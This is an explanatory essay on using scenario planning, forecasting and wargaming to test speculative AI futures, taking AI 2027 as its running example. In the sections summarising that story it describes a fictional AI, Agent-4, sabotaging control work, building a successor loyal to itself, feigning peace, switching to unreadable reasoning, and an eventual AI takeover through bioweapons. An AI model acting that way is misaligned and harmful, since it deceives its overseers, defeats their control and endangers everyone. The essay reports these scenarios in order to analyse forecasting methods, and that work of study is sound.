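# Testing speculative AI scenarios with methods from wargaming and scenario planning

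## What AI scenarios, scenario planning and wargames are

Scenario planning and wargaming are families of methods for thinking about futures that have too little precedent for ordinary statistics. Scenario planners write several accounts of how the future could unfold and test a plan against each. Wargamers assign people to opposing roles, ask them for decisions, and let the consequences shape the next round. Armies, oil companies and governments have used these methods for decades. People who study the risks of advanced AI adopted them more recently, often in the looser form of a single scenario, a step-by-step story about how artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people) might arrive and what would follow.

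Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, one of the most widely read of these stories, in April 2025. It goes month by month from the clumsy AI agents of mid-2025 to the end of human control, or an outcome short of that, around 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean came from AI policy. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

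The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its AI models to speed up research on the next. In February 2027 China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and the safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging work on keeping its successors under control. A committee of company and government people votes on what to do. In the "race" ending it votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself. That successor makes a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 an AI the two designed together kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending two committee members vote differently, so the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds new models whose reasoning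 people can read, and humans stay in charge, though at first only a small committee of them.

"Our goal is predictive accuracy," Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote, adding that they were not recommending either path. They also wanted to be concrete enough for others to check years later who had been right, and people have begun to check. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland gave several reasons for the second ending. The team wanted to show what success might look like, and worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain of doom than they were. They also tried for a while to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but could not make one realistic.

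### The choices inside one month

In the entry for February 2027, OpenBrain briefs the government on Agent-2, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone raises the idea of nationalising the company, but the President holds off on the advice of people from the tech industry and instead adds security requirements to a defence contract. These come too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2's weights. One of OpenBrain's AI monitors detects the transfer. The President orders cyberattacks in retaliation, but they do little damage because China has cut its main computing site off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

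Almost every one of those events could have gone differently. The President could have nationalised OpenBrain. The theft could have failed, happened in June, or gone unnoticed. If the retaliation had worked, China might have been more than two months behind in the autumn, and the committee would have faced a much easier vote.

An *arbitrary assumption* is one that the author could have made differently without breaking any stated rule or contradicting any evidence. Such an assumption can still be reasonable. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue at some length that Chinese intelligence could steal the weights, but their argument does not determine the month of the theft or the President's mood. In a note on an earlier defence contract, they say they doubt it is the most likely arrangement and that they "chose something specific for the sake of concreteness".

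Some parts of the story are better supported by evidence than others. For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, the AIs in the story are themselves accelerating AI research, so those trends offer little guidance. In the story, AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks in one year. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

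Even the year in the title of *AI 2027* was kept partly for convenience. While the team was writing, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion (the stage at which AIs doing AI research build AIs that are better at it) moved from 2027 to 2028. Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that they kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Other members of the team had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". This fits poorly with the aim of predictive accuracy, and the title makes it easy to mistake 2027 for the team's central estimate.

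The race ending depends most on what Agent-4 is assumed to want, and the team had less evidence for this assumption than for any other. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the story, listed six possibilities. An AI might adopt the goals in its written instructions, the goals its developers intended, or a distorted version of either. It might want reward itself, meaning high scores in training, or proxies, such as knowledge or power, that went along with high scores. Or it might want something else. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen each estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently. For reward, Kokotajlo said 50%, Lifland 20% and Larsen 5%. For the written instructions, they said 25%, 40% and 5% respectively. The story uses proxies, which all three put at 50% or higher, but Lifland, speaking from memory on AXRP, put the particular version in the story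 at perhaps 10% or 20%.

Lifland acknowledged that adding detail makes a story less likely to be true but gives people something definite to dispute. Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve this, because the whole story can still be improbable. Lifland supposed that each month has a 3% chance of something wild happening. An author who always picks the most likely outcome for the month will never include such an event, but if the months are independent, the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

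### Forecast, scenario, tabletop exercise, wargame

Readers often take a story like *AI 2027* or the outcome of a wargame for a forecast. These kinds of work overlap in practice, but they are useful for different things and go wrong in different ways.

| | What people do | What comes out | What would count as its being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Say how likely a defined event is by a given date | A probability or a range | Over many forecasts, events with a stated 80% chance happen far more or less often than that |
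| Scenario | Describe one way the future could unfold, with steps and causes | A story, with or without a probability | A step that could not happen or contradicts another; also events, if the story has dates or probabilities |
| Tabletop exercise | Discuss their response to a scripted crisis, often without an active opponent | Gaps in a plan, and people who have rehearsed it | A real crisis breaks the plan where the exercise found it sound |
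| Wargame | Play opposed roles and live with the consequences of their decisions | A record of decisions and reasons, which differs from one play to the next | Rulings about what an action achieves prove false, or players choose as the real decision-makers would not |

In a wargame, unlike a scenario, players make decisions and respond to the consequences. *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), includes both elements in its definition of wargames as representations of conflict. NATO's wargaming handbook similarly lists decisions by players, friction from the mechanics of the game, and feedback. The analyst Peter Perla once required "opposing sides" as well. By 2007, in a definition reproduced by the Naval Postgraduate School, he required only that events affect, and be affected by, the decisions of one or more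 human players. That definition includes games with many factions, and even a single person playing against a computer. Under any of these definitions, nobody knows how a wargame will end until people have played it, whereas a scenario's author can choose the ending alone.

People use the labels loosely. *AI 2027* draws partly on what its team calls a tabletop exercise, though it is closer to a wargame than to a discussion of a scripted crisis. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, 8 to 14 people start at April 2027 in the story and play for four hours, and each session goes differently.

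Scenarios are the hardest of the four to refute. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes its own AI scenarios as "not predictive" and meant to highlight plausible trajectories and critical decision points. Later events couldn't refute a scenario offered on those terms, though it might still be useless. The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues is easier to refute, because they gave dates and numbers and said they were trying to get them right.

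### Where the methods came from

In 1824 a Prussian officer, Georg von Reisswitz, published the rules of *Kriegsspiel* ("war game"), which officers played on a detailed map. Each side wrote orders. An umpire moved the pieces, settled losses with dice and tables, and told each side only what its troops could have seen. The army wanted practice in command, and prediction was not the main purpose of this or any other early version. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* still recommends wargames for much the same reason, as a "safe-to-fail" environment where people can learn from defeat without real losses. Wargaming has also been used outside war. General Carsten Breuer, who led the German government's coronavirus crisis team, recalls in the foreword to the Bundeswehr's wargaming handbook that the team used the "Prussian wargame method" to think through the next wave of infections.

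Modern scenarios owe most to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force in its early years. Herman Kahn, who worked there in the 1950s, wrote out step by step how a nuclear war might begin and proceed. No war between nuclear powers had happened, so planners had no record to study, and Kahn thought that those who refused to imagine one would miss flaws in their plans for deterring it. At Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and colleagues turned the idea into a business method. They wrote several contrasting futures for the oil market, including one with a sharp rise in prices, and asked managers whether their plans would hold up in each. Wack cared more about whether the managers had changed how they understood the business than about which future came true.

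### Measuring a forecast

Forecasters have a stricter standard to meet. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. The common measure of error is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

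Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. Perfect forecasts score zero, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Suppose eight of ten AI milestones arrive by their deadlines. A forecaster who gave each milestone an 80% chance scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. One who was certain of all ten scores 0.20, because each of the two misses has a squared error of 1. The score therefore penalizes overconfidence, but it also depends on how well a forecaster distinguishes the milestones that will arrive on time from those that won't. Someone who gave 95% to the eight that did and 10% to the two that didn't would score 0.004.

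A scenario can't be given a Brier score until someone breaks it into separate claims and assigns each a probability. Even then, one scenario is a small sample because its claims share causes. If AI progress is slow, dozens of them will be wrong together. General impressions are a poor substitute for scoring. Alexander wrote "He got it all right" about Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021 about the years to 2026, and then partly retracted it. The scenario had the US restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024, but this happened in late 2022. AI beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy about three years earlier than the scenario predicted, and a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen.

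### Better forecasts and better choices

A scenario or game has *predictive value* if the people who write, read or play it then make more accurate forecasts. It has *decision value* if they then make better choices. It can have one without the other. For example, a vivid story might raise a reader's estimate of some danger from a well-founded 5% to 30%. That makes the forecast worse, but it might also persuade the reader to buy a cheap safeguard that was already worth having at 5%. An accurate forecast of something that nobody can influence or prepare for doesn't change any decision.

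Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped for both. They compared their work to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan, and said that writing out a complete scenario made them notice questions they had missed. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain lets its AIs switch from reasoning in English to "neuralese", internal vectors that people cannot read. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Alexander hoped that real researchers facing that choice would remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in the story. If they do, and stay with English, the warning will have worked, but a comparison with events would count that part of the story as an error. Larsen has since moved from prediction towards advice. A later essay, which Larsen discussed with Axios for *First look* (2026), recommends that the US and China agree to a verified slowdown, and people can judge such a recommendation only by its decision value.

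Wargamers and scenario planners have procedures that take some of the choices away from an author. One is *adjudication*, deciding what each player's action achieves. If a referee or a rulebook settles whether the President's cyberattacks on China succeed, the answer no longer depends on what the author needs for the plot, although rulebooks vary widely in how much they leave to the referee. Another is the *red team*, people assigned to attack a plan or an argument, or to play the adversary as well as they can. A red team playing Beijing in February 2027 might steal the weights earlier, or wait for a better model. Someone can also check a scenario later by comparing its dated claims with what happened.

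*AI 2027* went through milder versions of all these methods. Its authors ran their exercises, took comments from more than a hundred people, and offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. They decided themselves which comments to accept.

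## How scenario planners choose and test assumptions

Scenario planners follow a set order of steps. At most steps, the scenario's author either gives up a choice or has to write it down where others can dispute it. The steps below mostly follow *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the UK's Government Office for Science. The example is a government deciding whether to spend heavily on protecting its AI companies' model weights from foreign spies.

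### The standard procedure

Planners begin by stating the decision the scenarios should inform, in what the Office calls a scoping question, and they return to it in every later exercise. An event belongs in a scenario only if it bears on that decision. For example, a dispute over nationalising OpenBrain would stay in if it affected who pays for security. Planners also have to choose how broad the question should be. A team could study the future of the car, of transport or of mobility, and the Office warns that a team that chose the car would probably miss wider changes in how people get around.

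Next, planners list the forces that could change the answer. Workshop participants go through six headings (political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental), which helps a group of engineers, for example, remember to consider the courts. They can still miss forces that none of them has heard of, so the Office suggests inviting outsiders or starting from a list researched beforehand.

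The group then charts each force by how important it is and how certain its outcome is. Planners call the important and near-certain forces *predetermined*, and every scenario must treat them the same way, according to the training company Mind Tools. This stops an author from, for example, shortening the time it takes to build a chip factory to make more chips available in the story. But a mistake at this step affects every scenario. A group that in 2024 had called American dominance in AI near-certain would have had no scenario for January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap competitor. According to *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), also from the Government Office for Science, that release ended America's "uncontested AI leadership".

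The forces that are both important and uncertain are called *critical uncertainties*. Planners usually pick two of them as axes, although FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, a guide to a widely used version of the method, allows one to three. The axes should be independent. If fast AI progress nearly always came with heavy Chinese spying, for instance, a scenario with only one of them would be close to impossible. Authors still have to choose among the independent pairs, and they probably have more freedom here than at any other step. The Office suggests starting with at least ten critical uncertainties, and ten give 45 possible pairs. One group working on the weights decision might choose the speed of AI progress and the effort China puts into theft. Another might choose how well security works and whether governments or companies pay for it, and would then plan for four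 quite different worlds.

Each axis runs between two extremes, so two axes give four scenarios, and the planners have to write all of them. A planner who firmly believes in one future must still describe three in which they are wrong. The Office also tells planners not to give a nice name to the future they prefer. Within each scenario, however, the writers choose the incidents, the people and the dates about as freely as Kokotajlo and colleagues did.

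Finally, planners name *signposts*, observable events that would show which scenario or assumption is proving right. With its 2026 AI scenarios, the Office asked government departments what they would need to measure to know which future they were heading for, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). A signpost limits what authors can claim afterwards if it is definite, such as "By June, a Chinese model matches the best American one on these five tests." "Tension over AI rises" is too vague because it would fit almost any year.

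### Ruling out combinations

Four scenarios are too few when more than two uncertainties matter. In *morphological analysis*, planners list every combination of outcomes (2ⁿ for *n* yes-or-no uncertainties) and cross out any that include two outcomes that could not occur together.

The Centre for Future Generations used this method for its AI scenarios. Three of its uncertainties serve as a small example. The first, "automation", is whether AI can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. The second, "race", is whether the US and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects, for instance of more than $10 billion, to beat each other to a decisive advantage. The third, "agreement", is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have made a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

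The Centre ruled out a race without automation because it thought AI would probably not become a top security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. This removes two of the eight combinations, one with an agreement and one without. The last two columns show invented probabilities for two people who accept the rule.

| Automation | Race | Agreement | Passes the check? | Someone who expects fast progress | Someone who expects slow progress |
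|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5% | 1% |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 60% | 4% |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 5% | 1% |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | 20% | 4% |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | 0% | 0% |
| No | Yes | No | No | 0% | 0% |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | 2% | 5% |
| No | No | No | Yes | 8% | 85% |

One person thinks an unrestrained race is the most likely future and the other gives it a 4% chance, yet neither is inconsistent. The check can't settle their disagreement. A scenario that passes has avoided only one kind of mistake, and it could still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

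The rule might also be wrong. Two governments could each spend $10 billion because they *expect* automation, and the two deleted rows would then have to be restored. A scenario would contradict itself if, for example, it had an agreement that included China but that China had refused to sign. The Centre deleted these rows because it judged them unlikely, which is a weaker reason to rule out a future than a contradiction.

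*Cross-impact analysis*, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised in the 1960s, allows for degrees. Planners estimate how much each event would raise or lower the chance of each of the others. Suppose they give automation a 40% chance, and a race a 70% chance if automation arrives and 20% if it doesn't. Then the overall chance of a race has to be

P(race) = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

If the same planners had earlier put a race at 60%, they must change at least one of their numbers. The Centre's rule amounts to replacing the 20% with zero, which would lower the chance of a race to 28%. The method requires planners to make their estimates consistent, but consistent estimates can still all be wrong. It is also laborious, since ten events require 90 of these pairwise judgements.

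A consistency check can rule out more than half of the possible scenarios. When the UK Government Office for Science made its first set of scenarios in 2023, it started with five uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. It then checked whether each outcome could plausibly occur alongside every other, which removed 19 combinations. Experts voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they found most diverse and informative, without voting on which were likely.

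### Starting from a plan

A planner can also begin with a plan and ask what would break it. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND set out this method, *assumption-based planning*, in 1993. They listed the assumptions behind a plan and looked for those that were both load-bearing (the plan would have to change if they failed) and vulnerable (they could fail within the plan's lifetime). For each one, they identified signposts, shaping actions that make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions that prepare for its failure.

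Suppose the US government plans to rely on its companies' lead over China to leave time for safety checks on a system like Agent-4. The plan assumes a lead of at least several months. This assumption is load-bearing, and it is vulnerable because a theft could wipe out the lead overnight. A Chinese model that matched the best American one would be a signpost. Paying for better security would be a shaping action, and working out the terms of a joint pause with China in advance would be a hedge.

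This is also a good way to read a scenario, because it separates the arbitrary assumptions that matter from those that only add detail. The race ending of *AI 2027* would probably still happen if the theft took place in April instead of February, but it would not happen if Agent-4 wanted what its developers intended. The method's weakness is that people can list only the assumptions they notice, and the ones they share with all their colleagues are the hardest to notice.

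Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, also at RAND, handed much of the searching to computers. They rejected the question of what the future will bring as unanswerable, as Urenio Watch explained in *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006), and looked instead for actions that make sense today across many possible futures. In their method, *robust decision making*, analysts build a model of the problem and run each candidate plan through thousands of combinations of the uncertain quantities. One common way to compare the results is by regret:

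regret of a plan in a future = result of the best plan for that future − result of this plan

A robust plan has low regret in most of the futures. The analysts then look for what the bad cases have in common, change the plan to deal with them, and run everything again.

A simple example shows how this can help people who disagree. Say that protecting the weights costs $10 billion and always works, and that a successful theft would cost $100 billion. A government that doesn't buy protection has a regret of $90 billion if spies steal the weights, and one that does has a regret of $10 billion if no one tries to steal them. On average, protection is worth buying if the chance of a successful theft without it is above 10%, so an official who puts that chance at 30% and one who puts it at 70% can agree to buy it.

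However, the thousands of futures differ only in the factors the analysts chose to vary. If every run of the model treats a theft as a $100 billion loss, no run will include a theft that starts a war. The problem is worse for advanced AI, because nobody has a tested model of how automated research, companies and rival governments would affect one another. Thousands of runs of an untested model could easily look like stronger evidence than they are.

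### The dispute over probabilities

Most scenario planners refuse to say how likely their scenarios are. EBSCO's *Scenario Planning* describes a more formal school that uses computer models to try to attach probabilities, but the recent AI scenario sets mostly don't follow it. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it. The Government Office for Science argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty, because even the range of possible outcomes is unknown.

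Probability estimates can also make people stop thinking. Montgomery and Nelson point out in *The Rise of the Futurists* (2020) that people tend to round small probabilities down to zero. Before September 2001, the FBI and the US aviation regulator had warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but did not act on them because they considered the plot highly unlikely. People also anchor on the first estimate they hear and adjust it too little in response to later evidence.

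Forecasts about AI may also be unreliable. The research group Convergence Analysis collected some of the evidence in a proposal for using scenario planning in AI governance. In a large survey of AI researchers, the answers changed with the wording of the questions. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, although another analysis of different AI questions found that they did better. After the Forecasting Research Institute had experts and skilled forecasters debate existential risks for months, the two groups' estimates of the risk from AI had not converged.

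In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021), Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run large forecasting tournaments, proposed combining scenarios with probabilities. Events can't refute a claim that a future is plausible, so scenario writers who never give probabilities don't learn from their mistakes. Without probabilities, a minister with five plausible scenarios also gets no help in dividing a budget among them.

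Without numbers, people may plan for whatever is most frightening. Montgomery and Nelson, who are critical of both approaches, cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely. Planning for such an attack encouraged the US to keep its weapons on hair-trigger alert, which raised the risk of an accidental war. Montgomery and Nelson also warn that adding detail to a story tends to make it seem more likely.

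There is good evidence on one part of the dispute, the charge of false precision. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into broad categories, like the "likely" and "very unlikely" of intelligence reports. The forecasts became less accurate, so at least some of the precision had been real. But the questions had clear answers that came fairly soon, so the result doesn't show that anyone can tell a 20% chance of an AI takeover from a 30% one.

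Planners also make probability judgments even when they refuse to use numbers. When they delete a combination as implausible, they treat its probability as roughly zero, without recording that estimate or being scored on it. A probability for a whole scenario is of little use, though, because it will be close to zero for any story as detailed as *AI 2027*. Probabilities are more useful for the rows of the table above, which cover all the possibilities and whose probabilities must add up to 100%, and more useful still for single events.

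Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman (2026), in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, turned this into a procedure for RAND and Metaculus. A team writes scenarios in the usual way, breaks them down into drivers and then into observable signals, and turns the signals into questions with definite answers. It keeps the questions whose answers would be most valuable. Forecasters give probabilities, and the team feeds these back into the scenarios. If a question resolves surprisingly, the team reconsiders the assumptions behind it. For the weights decision, one question might be whether any American AI company will report a theft of its best model's weights by the end of next year.

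This seems the most sensible way to settle the dispute. A public question can cover assumptions about thefts, treaties and spending, but it is much harder to write one about what an AI like Agent-4 secretly wants.

### How three groups built their AI scenarios

RAND's eight AGI scenarios have the simplest design. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) combines two axes. The first is whether one actor leads AGI development or several race closely. The second is whether the outcome empowers the United States, empowers its adversaries, weakens both, or comes from a halt to development. The team wrote a story for each of the eight combinations, with titles such as "Cold War 2" and "The AGI Coup". They interviewed 26 people to test and revise the stories, and published their interview questions.

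The team acknowledged several weaknesses: the axes are not fully independent, most of the interviewees were AI experts, and the team chose scenarios for their impact rather than their probability. They drew on assumption-based planning and discuss the key assumptions after each story. Key assumptions for the story in which a coalition of democracies leads include that the US stays ahead in research and talent, and that AGI makes enough money for private companies to keep investing.

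A bigger problem is that the second axis lists endings. In the standard procedure, the axes are causes, and the planners work out where they lead. Pavel and colleagues decided who wins first and then described a path to that ending, so the fact that they describe a path to American advantage is no evidence that such a path is easy to find. Readers can still use the stories to ask which assumptions each ending needs, which is roughly what the team intended.

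The Centre for Future Generations documented its choices much more fully. It began with 25 factors, kept nine that it considered reasonably independent of one another, and gave reasons for dropping others. It dropped security at AI companies on the grounds that security mostly matters through its effects on other factors, such as how quickly China catches up. That may be fair for a general set, but a government deciding whether to pay for security would want to include it.

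Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. The Centre published four rules for discarding some of them, including the one about races, and together these would leave 210. It then narrowed these to about ten storylines by grouping similar futures and discussing which were "must-haves" for policymakers. Most of the narrowing therefore relied on judgement rather than consistency. Even some of the rules were based on relevance. The Centre dropped futures in which powerful open-weight models (models anyone can download) exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy. Counting its scenarios would therefore give a badly misleading estimate of how often open models lead to disaster.

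Two of the rules also appear to contain errors. The settings printed for the open-weight rule delete the futures where guardrails fail, which are the ones the Centre meant to keep. For the other rule, the Centre defines a "narrow" American lead over China as less than a year in one place and at least a year in another. Under the second definition, the rule prevents an American company that is a year ahead of everyone from also being a year ahead of China. The error about open models evidently did not affect the stories, since *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, includes one about the misuse of open models, "Decentralised mayhem". Outsiders can catch these errors only because the Centre printed its rules, which few other AI scenario reports do.

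Comments from 20 experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, changed the results further. The Centre had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some of the experts suggested a long standoff instead, so the Centre wrote both endings. The final set has five scenarios with two endings each.

Convergence Analysis proposed a method for building scenarios rather than a finished set of them. It holds that the right list of uncertainties depends on the question. As an illustration, it combined three possibilities for AGI (in about five years, in about twenty, or no AGI and business as usual) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. Combining the two uncertainties is useful because the best outcome on one can depend on the other. Someone might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, but want it sooner if safety turned out to be easy.

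The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Hua and Belfield studied whether EU competition law would still work as AI develops, using factors that gave 486 combinations. They considered each factor mostly on its own, so they could have missed interactions between them. Kilian and colleagues had 14 factors and 15,116,544 combinations. They asked experts to forecast each factor and used a computer to find four scenarios that best captured the clusters in the answers. Convergence Analysis notes that these four scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the forecasts they came from, and it begins its own proposal by explaining why expert forecasts about AI are unreliable.

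## How a wargame decides what each move achieves

Even when planners choose their scenarios carefully, a writer decides how each event turns out. In a wargame, a referee or a rule decides instead. Suppose players take over *AI 2027* when the US president orders cyberattacks on China's main computing site in retaliation for the theft of OpenBrain's weights. The person playing the president can order the attacks but can't decide whether they work.

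Wargamers call the person who decides what each move achieves an adjudicator, umpire or referee. A referee can make arbitrary assumptions just as a scenario author can, so a wargame limits such assumptions only as far as its adjudication method does.

### Rules and referees

Under *rigid adjudication*, fixed rules determine every result. In *War Gamers' Handbook*, a guide for staff at the US Naval War College, Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues compare it to chess. A rule for the cyberattack might have the attacker roll a six-sided die, add 1 for each month of preparation, subtract 3 if the target has no link to outside networks, and require a total of at least 4. After one month of preparation, an attack on an isolated site would succeed only on a 6. Nobody can adjust that result during play, but it depends on the assumptions of whoever wrote the rule, who could as easily have subtracted 1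 as 3.

The writer of a wargame's rules has good data for some moves. In the talk *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, Tom Mouat (2025), who commands the British armed forces' wargaming school, takes a marksman's chance of a hit from the marksman's own record and a missile's reliability from trials. He puts politics, morale, influence and cyber operations in a separate group, where human nature or a lack of data matters more. Most of what happens in a story about advanced AI belongs in that group. A rulebook for a game about advanced AI would therefore consist largely of its writer's guesses, which would look much like test data on the page.

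A fixed rule can also preserve a bad assumption for years. Robert Rubel of the Naval War College describes a case in an essay printed in *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004). The college was using a RAND computer model to settle moves in a large student game, and the players commanding the air forces kept complaining about their results. The staff found that the model gave American tactical aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night. That figure dated from before aircrews had night-vision goggles and infrared imaging, and programmers had not changed it when they updated much of the model. Every run since aircrews got that equipment had repeated the mistake, and Rubel worried about what decisions people had based on those runs. Cases like this support the argument, made by Naval War College gamers in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, that adding technology to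 a wargame does not necessarily make it more rigorous.

Players can also learn to win by exploiting the rules. In NAVTAG, a computer game the US Navy once used for training, one officer kept his radars off until the program switched from two-minute turns to thirty-second ones. He knew the switch meant missiles were on their way, a warning no real captain would get, so he turned the radars on and shot the missiles down.

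*Free adjudication* relies on the referee's judgement alone. Burns and colleagues compare it to judging an art show. According to Hanley's *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (2017), the Prussians started with rigid rules, but semi-rigid and free adjudication became more popular as wargaming spread after their victories of 1866 and 1870. The Naval War College often uses free adjudication today, because its games about whole campaigns depend more on expert judgement than on rules. Its great advantage is that a referee can handle moves the rule-writers didn't foresee. If the president's player proposes to bribe a technician at the Chinese site, the referee can rule on it at once, while in a rigid game the player may have no way to try it.

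The referee now makes the assumptions, perhaps without noticing. Rubel points out that referees often have no time to explain their rulings, and may not know exactly why they made them beyond "professional judgment". A player might be told that a fifth of the force is gone and have to guess why. Real commanders also lack information, but this gap comes from how the game is run, so the player's next decision is weak evidence of what a commander would do in a war.

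With *semi-rigid adjudication*, the rules produce a result and the referee may adjust it. The more often the referee steps in, the more control the referee has over the results, and the less the rule-writer has. This is a sensible compromise if the referee steps in when a rule plainly doesn't fit the case, but it fails if the referee changes only unwelcome results. Admiral Matome Ugaki reportedly did this in Japan's games before the Battle of Midway, when he reduced the hits on Japanese carriers.

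### Letting the players argue

Rulings can also be closed or open. In *closed* adjudication, the referees work out the results without the players. In *open* adjudication, the opposing sides meet and settle the results in something like a chaired discussion. Players who know the subject can then object to a false assumption before later moves depend on it. However, players have a stake in the results, which referees are not supposed to have.

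*Matrix games* give this discussion a structure. Chris Engle invented them, according to *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, and Mouat, who has run them since 1988, wrote a widely used guide. In *Practical Advice on Matrix Games*, Mouat (2020) recommends a version in which a player states something that happens, its measurable effect, and several reasons it would work. The other players give reasons it wouldn't. For example, the president's player might say, "Our cyberattack stops China's main training run for a month, because we have been preparing it for years and have an agent inside the site." China's player could answer that the site is cut off from outside networks and has been on alert since the theft.

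In recreational games, the player then rolls two six-sided dice and needs 7 or more, adding 1 for each good reason in favour and subtracting 1 for each good reason against. If the reasons balance, the chance of success is 21 in 36, or 58%. One extra reason in favour raises it to 72% and two raise it to 83%, while one extra against lowers it to 42%. A facilitator who accepts or rejects a single reason therefore changes the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. Mouat sensibly advises facilitators to count a compelling reason as two and to lump several weak ones together, so that nobody wins by reciting a long list, but this gives the facilitator even more to decide.

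Mouat thinks a sensible argument should succeed automatically unless another player challenges it, because the aim is to build a credible story and keep it moving. A successful argument then becomes an "established fact" that players can cite to support later arguments. So if nobody in the room knows why a move would fail, it succeeds, and other moves come to depend on it. A group of diplomats might let China start using a stolen AI model within a week because none of them knows how much computing power that would take.

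The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which often runs matrix games, has seen problems of this kind. Dstl's *Beyond the Matrix* (2023) warns that players and adjudicators "don't know what they don't know", and that games drift towards the players' areas of expertise. The most senior person can crowd out other views. Matrix games also usually represent all the actors equally, which exaggerates the importance of some of them. Similar actions can get quite different rulings, even within one game. Dstl still considers matrix games useful for identifying the factors that matter in a problem, so that a team can then study them with a more structured method.

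Dstl built one such alternative, *Contested*, which it describes as essentially a matrix game with rigid adjudication. Players choose from a long list of actions, and a booklet lists each action's chances and possible effects in advance. Experts reviewed the entries and Dstl tested them in play. The fixed entries make rulings more consistent between games, but they give the designers a great deal of control over the story. Dstl acknowledges that it wrote the outcomes to drive play towards some kinds of situation and away from others. A critic can look up the entry for a cyberattack and argue that its odds are wrong, which is impossible with a ruling that a referee made on the spot and never wrote down.

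### Pooling separate judgements

For analytical games and high-level policy games, Mouat prefers the *estimative* method. After the arguments, each participant privately picks a card, from 10% to 90%, to estimate the action's chance of success. Everyone reveals their cards together. The facilitator takes the median, or the most common answer, and rolls percentage dice against it. The group can then briefly discuss any estimate far from the rest.

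The method is based on research on the wisdom of crowds. When people judge separately, some guess too high and others too low, so many of their errors cancel out, but people who talk first tend to copy one another. Taking the median also limits how far one person can skew the result. Suppose five people rate the cyberattack at 30%, 30%, 30%, 50% and 90%, and the 90% comes from the player who ordered it. The mean is 46%, but the median is 30%, and would still be 30% if that player had said 50%. Mouat warns that competitive players do "vote for themselves" in this way, and suggests that a facilitator may have to stop them from rating their own actions.

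This method limits how much any one participant's assumptions can affect the result, but a median can't remove an error that most of the group shares. Dstl warns that the cards risk reinforcing group-think. The estimates are also not fully independent, since everyone has just heard the same arguments. Jones (2025), in *Expressing Uncertainty*, notes that the odds in a matrix game also depend on how well players express or hide their doubts, so a confident bluff could raise everybody's estimate at once.

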